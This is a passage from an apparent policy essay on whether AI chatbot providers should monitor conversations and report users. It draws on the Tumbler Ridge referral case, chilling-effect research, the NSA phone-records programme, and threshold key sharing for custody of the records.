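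Christakis also asked all five chatbots how likely it was that unpublished academic ideas from one user's chat would leak to other users. Each described the risk as very low or extremely low and then recommended several precautions. Their answers are not reliable evidence of what employees do, but an ordinary user may have no better source.

A political group would find it even harder to prove that someone had misused its drafts. If an AI company published a rebuttal the day before a union launched a campaign against it, the union might suspect that someone had read its plans. But the company could have guessed the union's arguments, since political arguments are much easier to predict than the function of an enzyme.

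### Tumbler Ridge

The main evidence on referrals comes from a mass shooting in Canada. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a user who had described scenarios involving gun violence. Van Dort reports in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. OpenAI banned the account but didn't tell the police. Its vice president of global policy later explained to the Canadian government that the company had seen no "credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026).

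Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that, according to police, the same person killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. After the suspect's name became public, OpenAI discovered that the user had a second account, which the company's system for spotting returning banned users had missed.

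OpenAI now uses a lower threshold for referrals. Its staff can report a user who hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack if they still see a risk of imminent violence. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. In a letter dated 26 February, O'Leary wrote that under these criteria the company would refer the account it banned in June 2025. She also wrote that OpenAI developed the criteria with experts "several months ago", so it probably made the main change before the shooting. After the shooting, it promised to strengthen the criteria further, set up direct contacts with Canadian police and improve its detection of returning users.

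The case for a lower threshold is strong when the danger is a shooting. Few people planning one are likely to tell a chatbot the place and date, so a rule that requires those details will miss many of them. OpenAI may have been the only organisation that knew what this user had written, and banning the user alerted nobody else. Missing a referral is also much worse than making an unnecessary one, because it may lead to several deaths rather than an unwelcome visit from the police.

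But those visits can startle someone and make a situation more dangerous, according to Van Dort, who also notes OpenAI's concern about sending police to people who may not have broken any law. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that people also talk about violence in fictional, historical and political contexts, and that the company trains ChatGPT to recognise the difference. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, considers it "just not workable" to report every suspicion, according to The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026).

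OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. As Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out, the company gave no earlier figure for comparison, so outsiders can't tell how much the new criteria increased the number. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*. Other figures from OpenAI give a sense of scale:

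| How information reaches the authorities | Period in 2026 | Count | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments request content data | January–June | 146 | 24 |
| OpenAI refers a user to law enforcement | July–September | More than 200 | At least 67 |
| OpenAI reports child sexual exploitation | January–June | 126,597 | About 21,100 |

OpenAI now seems to approach the police about users more often than governments ask it for the content of conversations. It makes far more child-protection reports, which shows how many reports a provider can make when the law requires them. American providers must report child exploitation material they know about to a national clearing house or face heavy fines. Such material is probably easier to recognise than a plan for violence, so a duty to report threats might not produce as many reports.

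### Reporting duties since the shooting

No American law requires a provider to report a credible threat of violence, according to Van Dort. The Stored Communications Act lets a provider disclose a conversation if it believes in good faith that an emergency puts someone in danger of death or serious injury. Canadian privacy law also allows disclosure without requiring it. U.S. state chatbot laws have concentrated on other measures. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) explains, for example, that New York's law makes operators of AI companions refer users at risk of self-harm to crisis services. The European Union's Digital Services Act does require large online platforms to inform the authorities promptly about content that suggests a serious threat to life or safety, though this duty is much narrower than China's.

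Canada's Bill C-34, introduced four months after the shooting, would require chatbot companies to interrupt a conversation when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. It wouldn't require companies to call the police, but they would have to disclose their criteria for doing so, "if any", the number of notifications, and the name of each agency they notified. Future regulations under the bill could add further measures for such emergencies, which might include a duty to report.

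These disclosures would help outsiders judge how a company uses its discretion, but they cover only people who might cause death or serious bodily harm. If a provider told the police about a suspected nonviolent plot to falsify an election, it wouldn't have to include the referral in the count.

More legal changes may follow. In September, after media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the shooter, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety that autumn. It was unclear whether he meant this bill (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*). British Columbia has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI accountable (The Canadian Press, 2026, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*).

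The province has also sued OpenAI in California, arguing that the company had a duty to warn the police. No court has applied such a duty to an AI company before (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The province's attorney general says OpenAI has refused to give the provincial government the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). If that is right, OpenAI can choose whether to withhold a conversation after a disaster, as well as whether to report it beforehand.

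Van Dort proposes a duty modelled on the child-protection system. Providers would report serious threats to a central tipline, and independent experts would decide which ones to pass to the police. This would relieve companies of decisions they're poorly qualified to make. According to 620 CKRM, Laidlaw expects a legal minimum to differ little from the policy OpenAI says it already had, and thinks legislators would have to draft the minimum narrowly.

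Other Canadian commentators worry more about surveillance. Michael Geist (2026) recalls warnings that a 2021 proposal for compulsory monitoring and reporting would lead platforms to report too much and monitor lawful expression. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy argues that simply requiring companies to report private conversations would raise serious privacy concerns, and wants rules on how they design chatbots instead. *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an Epoch Times opinion article from a campaign group opposed to the bill, predicts that vague duties and large fines will push companies to send borderline conversations to the police. The bill's wording only partly supports this fear, since a company couldn't be in breach for failing to notify the police unless later regulations required it.

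### A referral standard for suspected power grabs

A reporting threshold as flexible as OpenAI's would work badly for power grabs. It would allow reviewers to report the strike coalition for its lists, memo and message schedule, even though nobody had mentioned an unlawful aim. If reviewers cleared 99% of the innocent conversations that the monitor flags, the hypothetical provider would report the remaining 1,470 or so each month, roughly 22 times OpenAI's recent rate for violence of all kinds. Reviewers would clear the law students first, so a large share of the reported conversations would probably come from people who were organising something.

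A report about a power grab may go to a ministry that is planning the takeover, whereas the police who might have received a report about the Tumbler Ridge suspect had no stake in that crime. If the provider mistakenly reported the opposition, the ministry would get the names and plans of opposition members without a judge approving a search. A correct report could be just as damaging, because it would warn the plotters and show them how much the provider knew.

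A provider that discovered a real coup plot and told nobody would have failed on a far larger scale than OpenAI did in June 2025. A complete ban on political referrals would therefore be hard to defend, particularly when the plot involves killing people.

A written standard could apply the ordinary rule to violent plots. Staff who find a credible plan to shoot legislators should report it whatever the plotters' politics, and American law allows this under an emergency exception. A plan to falsify a vote count without violence doesn't clearly fit that exception, so an American provider might not be allowed to volunteer those conversations at all. Under the standard, staff should not report such cases to the police by default, but the provider could still refuse further help, ban the accounts or ask a second team to examine the evidence.

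The standard should also prohibit sending a report to any agency whose leaders appear in the file or would benefit from the plot. It would need to name another recipient in advance, such as a court or a legislative committee with members from several parties, which Forethought suggests for flags about government use of AI. Van Dort's panel of experts would be suitable only if the government couldn't dismiss its members and the panel could send a case somewhere other than the police.

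This standard would miss some bloodless power grabs and delay action on others. A lower standard might help stop more of them, but only if the authority receiving the reports was willing to act. The provider should choose its recipients while the country is calm, because once two factions claim to be the government, sending a report to either one means taking a side.

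## Estimating how far monitoring deters lawful political organizing

A union may stop using AI for its plans because its staff expect that somebody might misuse the records, even if nobody ever does. This is a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful speech or activity because they think they are being watched.

### How fear changes a decision

Suppose the strike coalition's lawyer is deciding whether to ask a chatbot for a memo on emergency powers, which would save her half a day. She thinks there is a one in 100 chance that the request will reach the ministry and she will lose her job. Finding another would take a year, or about 220 working days. The expected loss is 2.2 days, so she writes the memo herself. If she put the chance at one in 1,000, the expected loss would be about a fifth of a day and she would use the chatbot.

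Her decision depends on what she believes the odds are, even if she is wrong. A provider with a careful monitor and honest reviewers may deter as many people as a careless one if users can't tell the two apart. Her fear of being flagged may also be realistic. At the error rate that Sun and colleagues calculated for innocent requests that resemble an attack, someone who had ten such conversations in a month would have about a 92% chance of being flagged at least once. She can't know what would happen after a flag, and news of subpoenas for the names of government critics would probably make her expect the worst.

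She also has to guess what the monitoring is meant to catch. If she knew the provider acted only on plans for violence, she could ask about emergency powers without worrying. But if the rule covers "suspected power grabs", she can't tell whether her memo counts, and she may avoid related topics too. Publishing a precise rule would reassure her, but also help plotters avoid detection.

### A model of dissent and self-censorship

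Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, turn this reasoning into a mathematical model. Each person wants to express a certain level of dissent, between 0 and 1, and may express less. An authority tolerates dissent up to a limit. It notices an act of dissent *a* with probability

ν + (1 − ν) × *a*

where ν (nu) is the strength of its surveillance, also between 0 and 1. Louder dissent is therefore easier to notice. The person's boldness measures how much each unit of expressed dissent is worth to them, and severity measures how much a punishment hurts.

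Take someone with a desired dissent of 0.6 and a boldness of 2, facing an authority with a tolerance of 0.2 and a fixed punishment of severity 1. Speaking freely instead of stopping at the limit is worth 2 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.8 to this person. The expected punishment depends on surveillance:

- With ν = 0.2, it is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68, so the person speaks freely.
- With ν = 0.6, it is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84, so the person retreats to the limit of 0.2.

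Better surveillance silences this person even though the law and the punishment stay the same. Among equally bold people, those with a desired dissent between 0.2 and 0.5 censor themselves under the weaker surveillance. Under the stronger surveillance, that range extends to 0.625. People with the strongest views keep speaking because they would lose the most by staying silent.

The pattern reverses if the punishment grows with the offence. Moderate dissenters then say what they want, while people with stronger views tone them down to a ceiling. For someone with a boldness of 0.8, the same improvement in surveillance lowers the ceiling from 0.475 to 0.35. But if a person's boldness exceeds the severity, the ceiling in the formula rises as surveillance improves. An authority that notices nearly everything will notice a mild statement too, so toning down a statement does little to protect the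 speaker.

Daymude and colleagues also simulated an authority that governs 100,000 people and keeps any small policy change that leaves it better off. In one run, the authority at first tolerated more and more dissent, then gradually lowered the limit while increasing surveillance and the severity of punishment. People held back a little of their dissent at first and then almost all of it. Harsh punishments put little burden on the authority once most people were silent, because few remained to punish. The bolder the population was on average, the longer this took, and against a bold enough population the authority almost never found a policy that suppressed dissent. A government that inherited a working cross-user monitor would have much of the surveillance in place from the start.

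This is theory, and its historical examples illustrate it but don't test it. People in the main model decide separately, so it contains no organisers whose silence would affect anyone else.

### Wikipedia after the Snowden leaks

The best-known evidence from real behaviour dates from June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed online surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) chose 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched a Homeland Security list of terrorism keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". He totalled their monthly page views from January 2012 to August 2014, then fitted one trend line to the months before the leaks and another to the months after.

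Views of the articles immediately dropped by over 30%. The article on Hamas distorted the totals because its views rose sharply during two conflicts in Gaza. Without it, the immediate drop was just under 25%, and views kept falling. English Wikipedia as a whole lost about 15% of its views at the same time, which leaves roughly ten percentage points that fear of surveillance might explain. Penney also reports that Marthews and Tucker found a 5% fall in Google searches for sensitive terms. According to Penney, Preibusch studied Bing searches and a privacy browser and found that users' new caution faded quickly.

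Penney's figures became evidence in a lawsuit against the NSA, and the Justice Department asked a statistician to examine them. Salzberg (2019), in *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, objected that 35 of the 48 articles had peaked before May 2013, so the leaks couldn't have started their decline. He argued that allowing only one break in the data, in June 2013, makes earlier changes look like effects of the leaks. He also found no long-term decline in data that ran to 2018. Penney (2019), in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, answered that Salzberg had relied on articles that few people consider sensitive, such as those on Iran and Pakistan. Views of the 23 articles that survey participants rated most sensitive rose until June 2013 and fell afterwards.

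The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) adds that Penney counted only desktop views while readers were moving to phones. That shift could explain some of the slow decline, but hardly a sudden drop. The data are fairly good evidence that some readers avoided these articles for a while, but not that the effect was permanent.

### A field experiment in Switzerland

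An experiment can separate the effect of fearing surveillance from the effect of other news. Festic, Büchi and colleagues (2026), in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, followed a representative sample of 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland. Every three days for six weeks, participants received a notification and a short news article on a sensitive topic. Each time, there was a 70% chance, decided at random, that both would mention data collection. For example, one article reported a new abortion ban in some US states, while the version that mentioned data collection reported that women were deleting period-tracking apps because of the ban. Participants thought the study was about online news.

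A participant's comfort with sharing an opinion online fell by 0.17 points on a five-point scale after they read about data collection. The researchers also invited participants to search for information on the topic and paste a link, and to answer a personal question. The odds of doing the search fell by 13%, and the odds of answering the question fell by 23%. If half of participants would otherwise have done each task, about 47% would do the search and 44% would answer the question.

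These effects are small, but the articles raised participants' sense of being watched by only about 0.04 points on a five-point scale, and nobody faced a penalty. In later group discussions, some participants said they held back less in the study than in daily life because they trusted the university. But people who happened to receive more of the surveillance articles were not clearly less comfortable overall, except about searching, so the effect looks mostly like a passing reaction. The topics were also everyday ones, so we can't infer from the experiment how much someone planning a strike would hold back.

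In *The Risks of the 'Observer Effect' from Being Watched by AI*, Saha (2025) describes his own study of people who knew that researchers were monitoring their social media. Some posted less often and expressed fewer emotions. He gives no effect sizes in the article.

### What chatbot users say

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, of whom 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Each participant also rated 30 invented cases in which somebody received their conversations, with the details chosen at random. The ratings did not differ significantly by whether the recipient was a government agency, a hospital or a technology company. Participants cared more about consent and the removal of personal details, though even collecting data without telling them lowered a case's rating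 by only about four points out of 100.

Participants considered sharing inappropriate in general, with an average rating of 38 out of 100, and none of the cases mentioned a punishment. We therefore can't conclude that people don't mind a government reading their chats. Someone with nothing to fear from a ministry may well rate sharing with it the same as sharing with a hospital, but a strike organiser probably wouldn't.

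*Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (Kaleva, Zhan et al., 2026) reports interviews with 18 American women, some of whom faced a real possibility of punishment. All had asked chatbots about sexual or reproductive health, and 15 felt comfortable or neutral about doing so. But among those living in states that ban abortion, six avoided asking chatbots about it because of the legal risk, and only two had asked or would ask. Four women in states where abortion is legal would also avoid asking, some for fear of legal consequences. One had no legal worries of her own but didn't want to leave data that somebody might subpoena.

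Eighteen interviews are too few to give a reliable percentage, but they suggest that people who are relaxed about chatbots in general can become very cautious about one topic they think could get them prosecuted. Most of the women also believed that companies keep copies of conversations after users delete them, so a provider's promise to delete records may not reassure people much.

| Evidence | What the researchers recorded | Behaviour or stated concern | Result |
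|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia traffic | Page views | Behaviour | Drop of just under 25%, against 15% for the whole site |
| Swiss experiment, searching and disclosing | Whether people pasted a link or answered a question | A small act at the researchers' request | Odds down 13% and 23% |
| Swiss experiment, opinions | Comfort rating | Stated concern | Down 0.17 points out of five |
| ChatGPT survey | Ratings and users' own accounts of their topics | Stated concern and self-reported use | 82% call chats sensitive |
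| Reproductive-health interviews | Accounts of past choices and of what women would do | Self-reported behaviour and intentions | Six avoided abortion questions in states with bans, two did not |

### The missing studies of activists

There seems to be no published study of whether activists, party workers or journalists use AI differently because they fear monitoring. The closest evidence is indirect. Tran and colleagues cite research on journalism and fact-checking organisations that were concerned about what companies do with chat data, and so adopted open chatbot models, which they can run on their own computers.

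Research on Hong Kong's national security law deals more directly with political opposition, though it doesn't involve AI. Daymude and colleagues cite a study of Twitter users there who deleted or restricted their accounts, removed old posts and moved away from sensitive topics after the law passed. Festic and colleagues summarise a survey of 504 Hong Kong residents that found no direct effect on political expression on Facebook. Opponents of the government feared the law more, but they responded by guarding their privacy more carefully and were more politically active. Both findings could be right if people took down their public posts and organised in private.

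### People who worry and keep typing

Sceptics can reply that people say they worry about privacy but don't change their behaviour. In the ChatGPT survey, 47% of users discussed their health with the chatbot, 35% their finances and 19% politics, although on average they doubted their chats would stay private. *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026) reports that most participants did nothing to protect their privacy in emotional conversations with chatbots. These findings are a good reason to doubt that monitoring would silence the general public.

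Tran and colleagues recruited people who were already using ChatGPT, so they couldn't count anyone whom fear had driven away. Continued use can also hide which topics people avoid. One of the women Kaleva and colleagues interviewed had wanted to ask Microsoft's Copilot about miscarriage but decided not to. She would still appear as an active user in a company's statistics.

A more common answer is that studies should focus on organisers rather than average users, because a government can disable a movement by frightening a few organisers. Arithmetic gives this some support. If 5% of a strike's 10,000 supporters drop out from fear, the strike still goes ahead. But suppose it depends on four people: the lawyer, the keeper of the workplace lists, the treasurer and the person who coordinates messages. If each has a 5% chance of quitting from fear, the chance of losing at least one is 19%. If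 each has a 20% chance of quitting, the chance of losing at least one is 59%.

However, the people who lead strikes are probably bolder than average, and most have already accepted greater risks than having their chatbot use logged. They can also stop using AI and still strike. The Hong Kong survey suggests that frightened opponents may become more careful but stay active. Organisers are still the right people to study, but nobody has shown that monitoring would make many of them quit organising.

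One cautious person could still change how everyone else in the coalition works. If its lawyer tells the 40 staff not to put members' names or strike dates into a chatbot, most will obey, however bold they are. Fear of monitoring may also affect people outside the staff more than the staff themselves. A warehouse worker who is undecided about the strike may not ask a chatbot whether an employer can sack strikers, and may stay at work because she never learns the answer.

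### Membership lists in American law

American courts have long accepted that exposing a group's members can weaken it as much as banning it. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the state was trying to expel the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a civil-rights organisation, and demanded the names and addresses of its Alabama members. The NAACP identified its officers but not its ordinary members, and a state court fined it $100,000. The NAACP showed that members whose names had come out earlier had lost jobs and faced threats of violence. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in its favour, reasoning that the state's demand would have made such reprisals possible, even though private citizens carried them out.

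*Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) extended this protection to a routine collection of names. California required charities to give its attorney general a confidential list of their major donors. About 60,000 charities renewed their registration each year, but the state rarely used the lists to investigate fraud. Its staff had also accidentally put nearly 2,000 confidential filings online. The Court struck down the requirement 6–3, holding that a state must narrowly tailor such a demand to an important purpose. The risk of deterring donors was enough to trigger this test, even without proof that each charity's donors faced reprisals.

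Much of this reasoning fits AI logs. A list of accounts in a cluster about the general strike would be close to a membership list, and the conversations would also reveal each person's role and doubts. If a law made providers record everyone's political work in case some of it belonged to a plot, the coalition could argue that the state was again collecting sensitive names in bulk and using few of them. The government would reply that stopping a coup matters more than policing charities, and a court might well agree, but it would still have to ask whether a narrower demand could work. In *Bonta* the Court suggested that the state could subpoena a particular charity instead, so the ruling offers less protection against a demand for one organiser's account.

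Two other obstacles are more serious. The First Amendment restrains governments, so it doesn't stop a provider from compiling such a list on its own initiative. The NAACP could also refuse to hand over its list because it held the list itself, but when a provider holds the records, the demand goes to the provider, and a gag order may keep the coalition from learning of it.

The coalition would also struggle to sue over fear alone. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled that people who objected to the Army's surveillance of civilian politics could not sue, because they hadn't shown a specific harm beyond the chilling effect itself. If the coalition merely stopped using a chatbot because it feared being monitored, a court could reject its suit for the same reason.

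### What the coalition would give up

The coalition would probably keep using AI for leaflets, translations and press releases, since it plans to publish them anyway. It would stop using AI for its workplace lists, legal memo and message schedule. Suppose these make up 150 of its 400 conversations a month, and each would have saved two hours. The coalition would lose 300 hours a month, or nearly two full-time jobs out of 40.

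A union that uses a lawyer instead of an AI because it fears being logged could absorb the delay in an ordinary month, but speed matters more in a crisis. If the government declares an emergency on Friday evening and the strike is due on Monday, a lawyer who needs two days to write a memo will finish on Sunday night. The ministry's lawyers could have an AI draft within an hour and spend the weekend preparing to ban the strike. They have no reason to fear a log that their own government can demand, and their contract may not allow the provider to keep one.

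Which side monitoring deters more depends on who holds the records and who can demand them. A candidate who wants strict AI laws may be reluctant to draft a campaign plan on an AI company's system, even when the government is friendly, while a rival whom the industry supports can use the same system without worrying.

A large union federation could avoid much of this harm by running an open model on its own computers, but a new movement might lack the money or skills to do so.

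Someone who favours monitoring could count deterrence as a benefit, because plotters have more to lose than strike organisers. Plotters who fear being logged may go back to human lawyers and aides, who might report them or refuse to help. This helps against plotters who are out of power, but a head of state or an AI executive who expects to control the records has much less to fear from them.

A provider could measure some of the deterrence before it expanded a monitor. It could announce the change in a few randomly chosen regions first, then compare how many accounts there and elsewhere still asked about strikes or emergency powers. If 50,000 accounts normally asked and 5% stopped, the count would fall by 2,500, which would be easy to see even in statistics with enough noise added to protect individuals. But if all 40 of the coalition's staff stopped, the noise would hide the change, just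 as it hides small conspiracies.

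## Choosing who holds the records

The strike coalition's lawyer would worry less about asking for a memo on emergency powers if the ministry had no way to obtain her request. Whether the ministry can obtain it depends largely on who has custody of the records (the holder). The provider can keep them, or pass them to a government agency or an independent body such as a foundation. It can also encrypt them and divide the key among several keyholders, none of whom can open a record alone. Or it can leave the records on users' devices or never make them, in which case there is no holder.

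| Holder | Who can compel it | Who can corrupt it | Can it spot an operation across accounts? | If its government is grabbing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Any government with power over the company | Executives and employees | Yes, on its own service | The government demands the records, or executives volunteer them |
| Government agency | Courts and legislators, if the agency obeys them | Officials and whoever appoints them | Yes, and across providers | The plotters may already have the records |
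| Independent body | The government of the country where it operates | Directors, staff and funders | Yes, and across providers | The government demands the records or replaces the directors |
| Five keyholders, any three of whom can open a record | A government that can compel three of them | Anyone who wins over three of them | Only if a monitor can read the traffic separately | The outcome depends on how many keyholders the government can reach |
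| Nobody | No one, for past records, though police can seize devices | The device's owner | No | The government has to seize devices or order recording to begin |

### How the NSA searched a country's phone records

The United States has tried both government and company custody for one enormous set of records. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NSA began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, and from 2006 it did so with the approval of the secret foreign-intelligence court. The records listed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but nothing the callers said. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) describes how a search worked:

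1. One of 22 designated NSA officials decided that there was a reasonable suspicion linking a phone number to terrorism.
2. An analyst retrieved every number that had been in contact with it over the past five years.
3. The analyst could then retrieve the contacts of those numbers, and the contacts of those contacts, without any further grounds for suspicion.

If every number had 75 contacts, one suspect would lead to 75 numbers in one step, 5,625 in two and about 422,000 in three. If a suspect had once phoned a union's office, everyone else who had phoned that office would be two steps from the suspect. The NSA started searches from about 300 numbers in 2012. The board estimated that, under a newer automated system, a year of such searches could copy the complete calling records of 1.5 million numbers into a second database. Analysts could search that database for any valid foreign-intelligence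 purpose. The court's rules set no limit on how long the NSA kept the copies and didn't require it to log who looked at them.

President Obama defended the programme's purpose in a January 2014 speech (govinfo, 2014). One of the September 11 hijackers had phoned an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego. The NSA saw the call but couldn't tell that it came from inside the United States. Obama said the programme was meant to close that gap, and that after a bombing it could quickly show whether the attackers belonged to a larger network.

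The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, had access to classified material and was much less impressed. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, who wasn't planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. Otherwise, the programme mostly gave investigators more contacts for people they already knew about, or reassured them that a foreign plot had no American connection. The board recommended ending the programme, though two of its five members disagreed.

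The majority also considered the drawbacks serious. It expected activists and journalists' sources to avoid calls that could identify them, although it couldn't measure how many did. It found no deliberate abuse, but the NSA had accidentally broken the rules from the start. In 2009 the court concluded that the agency's systems "were never adequately designed to comply" with the rules, and the court had little means of checking compliance itself. A future government could also loosen the rules while keeping the database, for example by letting agencies use it for purposes other than counterterrorism.

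A defender of monitoring for power grabs could object that a tool against rare disasters may go many years without a success. The board partly accepted this argument, writing that if the harm to privacy had been minor, the programme might have been worth keeping in case it helped one day. Because the harm was serious, the board wanted strong evidence that the programme worked. A provider might run a political monitor for decades before it could produce such evidence. By the board's reasoning, the provider would first have to make the monitor much less harmful to innocent people, and choosing a better holder for the records is one way to do that.

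### What changed when phone companies kept the records

Obama wanted to keep the ability to search phone records without the government holding them. Privacy advocates thought that taking the records out of the government's hands could reduce the risk of unauthorised or overly broad searches by the NSA, according to PBS. But Obama saw problems with both alternatives his advisers had suggested. If the companies held the records, they might have to change their procedures in ways that raised new privacy concerns. If a third party held them, it would be performing what was essentially a government function, at greater expense and perhaps with less accountability.

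In the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, Congress chose to have the phone companies hold the records. The NSA had to get the court's approval for an identifier, such as a phone number, before the companies supplied the records connected with it. A search could extend two steps from that identifier instead of three, a limit Obama had already imposed in 2014. If each number had 75 contacts, this limit cut the reach of one search from about 422,000 numbers to 5,625.

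The change ended the NSA's collection of nearly everyone's phone records. An official who wanted to look up a critic's calls could no longer search the agency's own database, and would have needed the cooperation of a judge and a phone company. This is an improvement for a political movement, because most of its members would never appear in the agency's files.

But moving the records didn't make the searches small. In 2017 the NSA had only 40 targets under the new system but received about 534 million call records, counting duplicates. It also didn't prevent mistakes. In 2018 the agency announced that it was deleting all the records it had obtained under the Act since 2015, because companies had sent some that it had no authority to receive and it couldn't separate them from the rest. It shut the programme down in early 2019, and the legal authority for it lapsed the following year. The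 same oversight board reported in 2020 that the new version had cost about $100 million over four years and had only twice given the FBI information it didn't already have.

The government could also still get phone records from the companies with the usual subpoenas, orders and warrants, as the board pointed out when it recommended ending the original programme. Moving a strike organiser's records from an agency to a company therefore makes her safer from a search of the whole population, but not from a demand that names her.

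The 2015 arrangement would also be poor at finding hidden operations. A judge can approve a search that starts from a suspect's phone number, but a provider looking for unknown plotters has no identifier to submit until somebody compares accounts. The provider could run that comparison itself and let a court decide which results leave the company, but this would still create a list of politically active people.

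That list is the main difference between an AI provider and a phone company. Obama described the NSA's database as a consolidation of records that phone companies already kept for business purposes, according to govinfo's text of the speech. An AI provider may keep conversations for its own reasons, but it has no comparable need to group accounts that discuss a general strike. If a law required it to create such clusters and keep them available for official searches, the company would in practice be running a government database. The board advised against making phone companies keep records for the government's benefit.

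### Giving the records to an agency or an independent body

A government agency could get the widest view of hidden operations. If an operation divided its work between two providers, an agency that collected records from both could still see all of it. The agency could also compare the records with police files. These abilities would help against a faction outside the government, provided the agency stayed loyal to the constitution.

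If the head of state were leading the power grab, the same agency could search the opposition's work without asking a company or a judge. The officials who controlled the records could also delete the evidence against themselves. Forethought considers heads of state among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup, so government custody fails in one of the cases where monitoring is most needed.

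An independent body could also combine records from several providers, and it wouldn't sell products or lobby against AI laws. An opposition member's aide could use a provider's AI to draft an amendment about chatbots with less fear that the provider's lobbyists would later search for it. But the provider still has to receive the aide's words to answer them. Unless the provider then deletes its copy, storing the records with an independent body adds a second place from which the draft can leak.

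The new body would also need an office, staff and money, all of which a government can threaten. It could face the same subpoenas as a provider and might have fewer lawyers to resist them. In the phone case, the board rejected a third-party holder because it would raise difficult questions about liability, accountability and data security, and because others might gradually find new uses for the records.

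The board's history shows how fragile independence can be. It is a small executive-branch agency with five members, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, and no more than three may belong to one party. It had no members from January 2008 until August 2012. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum. An advisory board without a quorum can't publish much, but a board that held political records would still have them, and whoever filled the empty seats would control them.

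A founder could strengthen an independent body with an endowment, long terms for its directors, and a rule that several outside institutions choose them. These measures would help it withstand a government that disliked its work, but would do little if officials were willing to send police to seize its servers. An independent body therefore protects better against corporate misuse of the records than against a coup by people already in government.

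### Dividing the key among five people

Threshold key sharing removes the need to trust a single holder. The records stay encrypted, and opening one requires a minimum number of keyholders to act together, such as any three of five.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a simple way to do this in 1979. It relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola. Suppose the secret key is the number 7. The system chooses two random numbers, here 3 and 2, and uses them to write the formula

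f(*x*) = 7 + 3*x* + 2*x*²

It gives each keyholder one value of the formula, called a share:

- Keyholder 1 gets f(1) = 12.
- Keyholder 2 gets f(2) = 21.
- Keyholder 3 gets f(3) = 34.
- Keyholder 4 gets f(4) = 51.
- Keyholder 5 gets f(5) = 72.

It then deletes the formula. If keyholders 1, 2 and 3 cooperate, they can recover the secret as 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. Any other three can do the same with different multipliers. Keyholders 1 and 2 alone know only that the secret is keyholder 3's share minus 27, so it would be 7 if that share were 34 and 8 if it were 35. Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic in which every possible secret is equally likely to someone who has only two shares.

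A careful designer would never let anyone assemble the whole key, because whoever had it could open every record. In a related method called threshold decryption, the system encrypts each record with a separate key and then encrypts that key too. Each keyholder who approves a request uses their share of the whole key to compute a partial result for that record. Three partial results open the record without opening any others.

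Suppose there is a 10% chance that an attacker bribes, threatens or hacks any given keyholder, and that what happens to one doesn't affect the others. The chance that the attacker gains at least three is:

- Exactly three: 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.81%
- Exactly four: 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.045%
- All five: 0.1⁵ = 0.001%

The total is about 0.86%, or less than a tenth of the risk with one holder.

### When one government can reach every keyholder

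That calculation fails if all five keyholders answer to the same government. Even if they are a judge, a civil servant, a university, a charity and a company, that government can send police to all of them at once. If the whole 10% risk came from that possibility, the chance of losing three keyholders would also be 10%, and dividing the key would not have reduced the risk.

A more realistic estimate includes both kinds of risk. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the government attempts a power grab while the records exist, and that it then takes over every keyholder within its reach. The other keyholders still face their separate 10% risks:

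| Keyholders within the government's reach | Chance that the records open during a power grab | Total chance that the wrong people open the records |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more | 100% | 5.8% |
| Two | 27% | 2.2% |
| One | 5.2% | 1.1% |
| None | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The percentages are invented, but the jump between two keyholders and three would appear with any plausible figures. A designer should therefore ensure that no government has power over more than two of the five keyholders. They should also look for other weaknesses the keyholders have in common. If all five use the same software, for example, a single flaw could expose every share.

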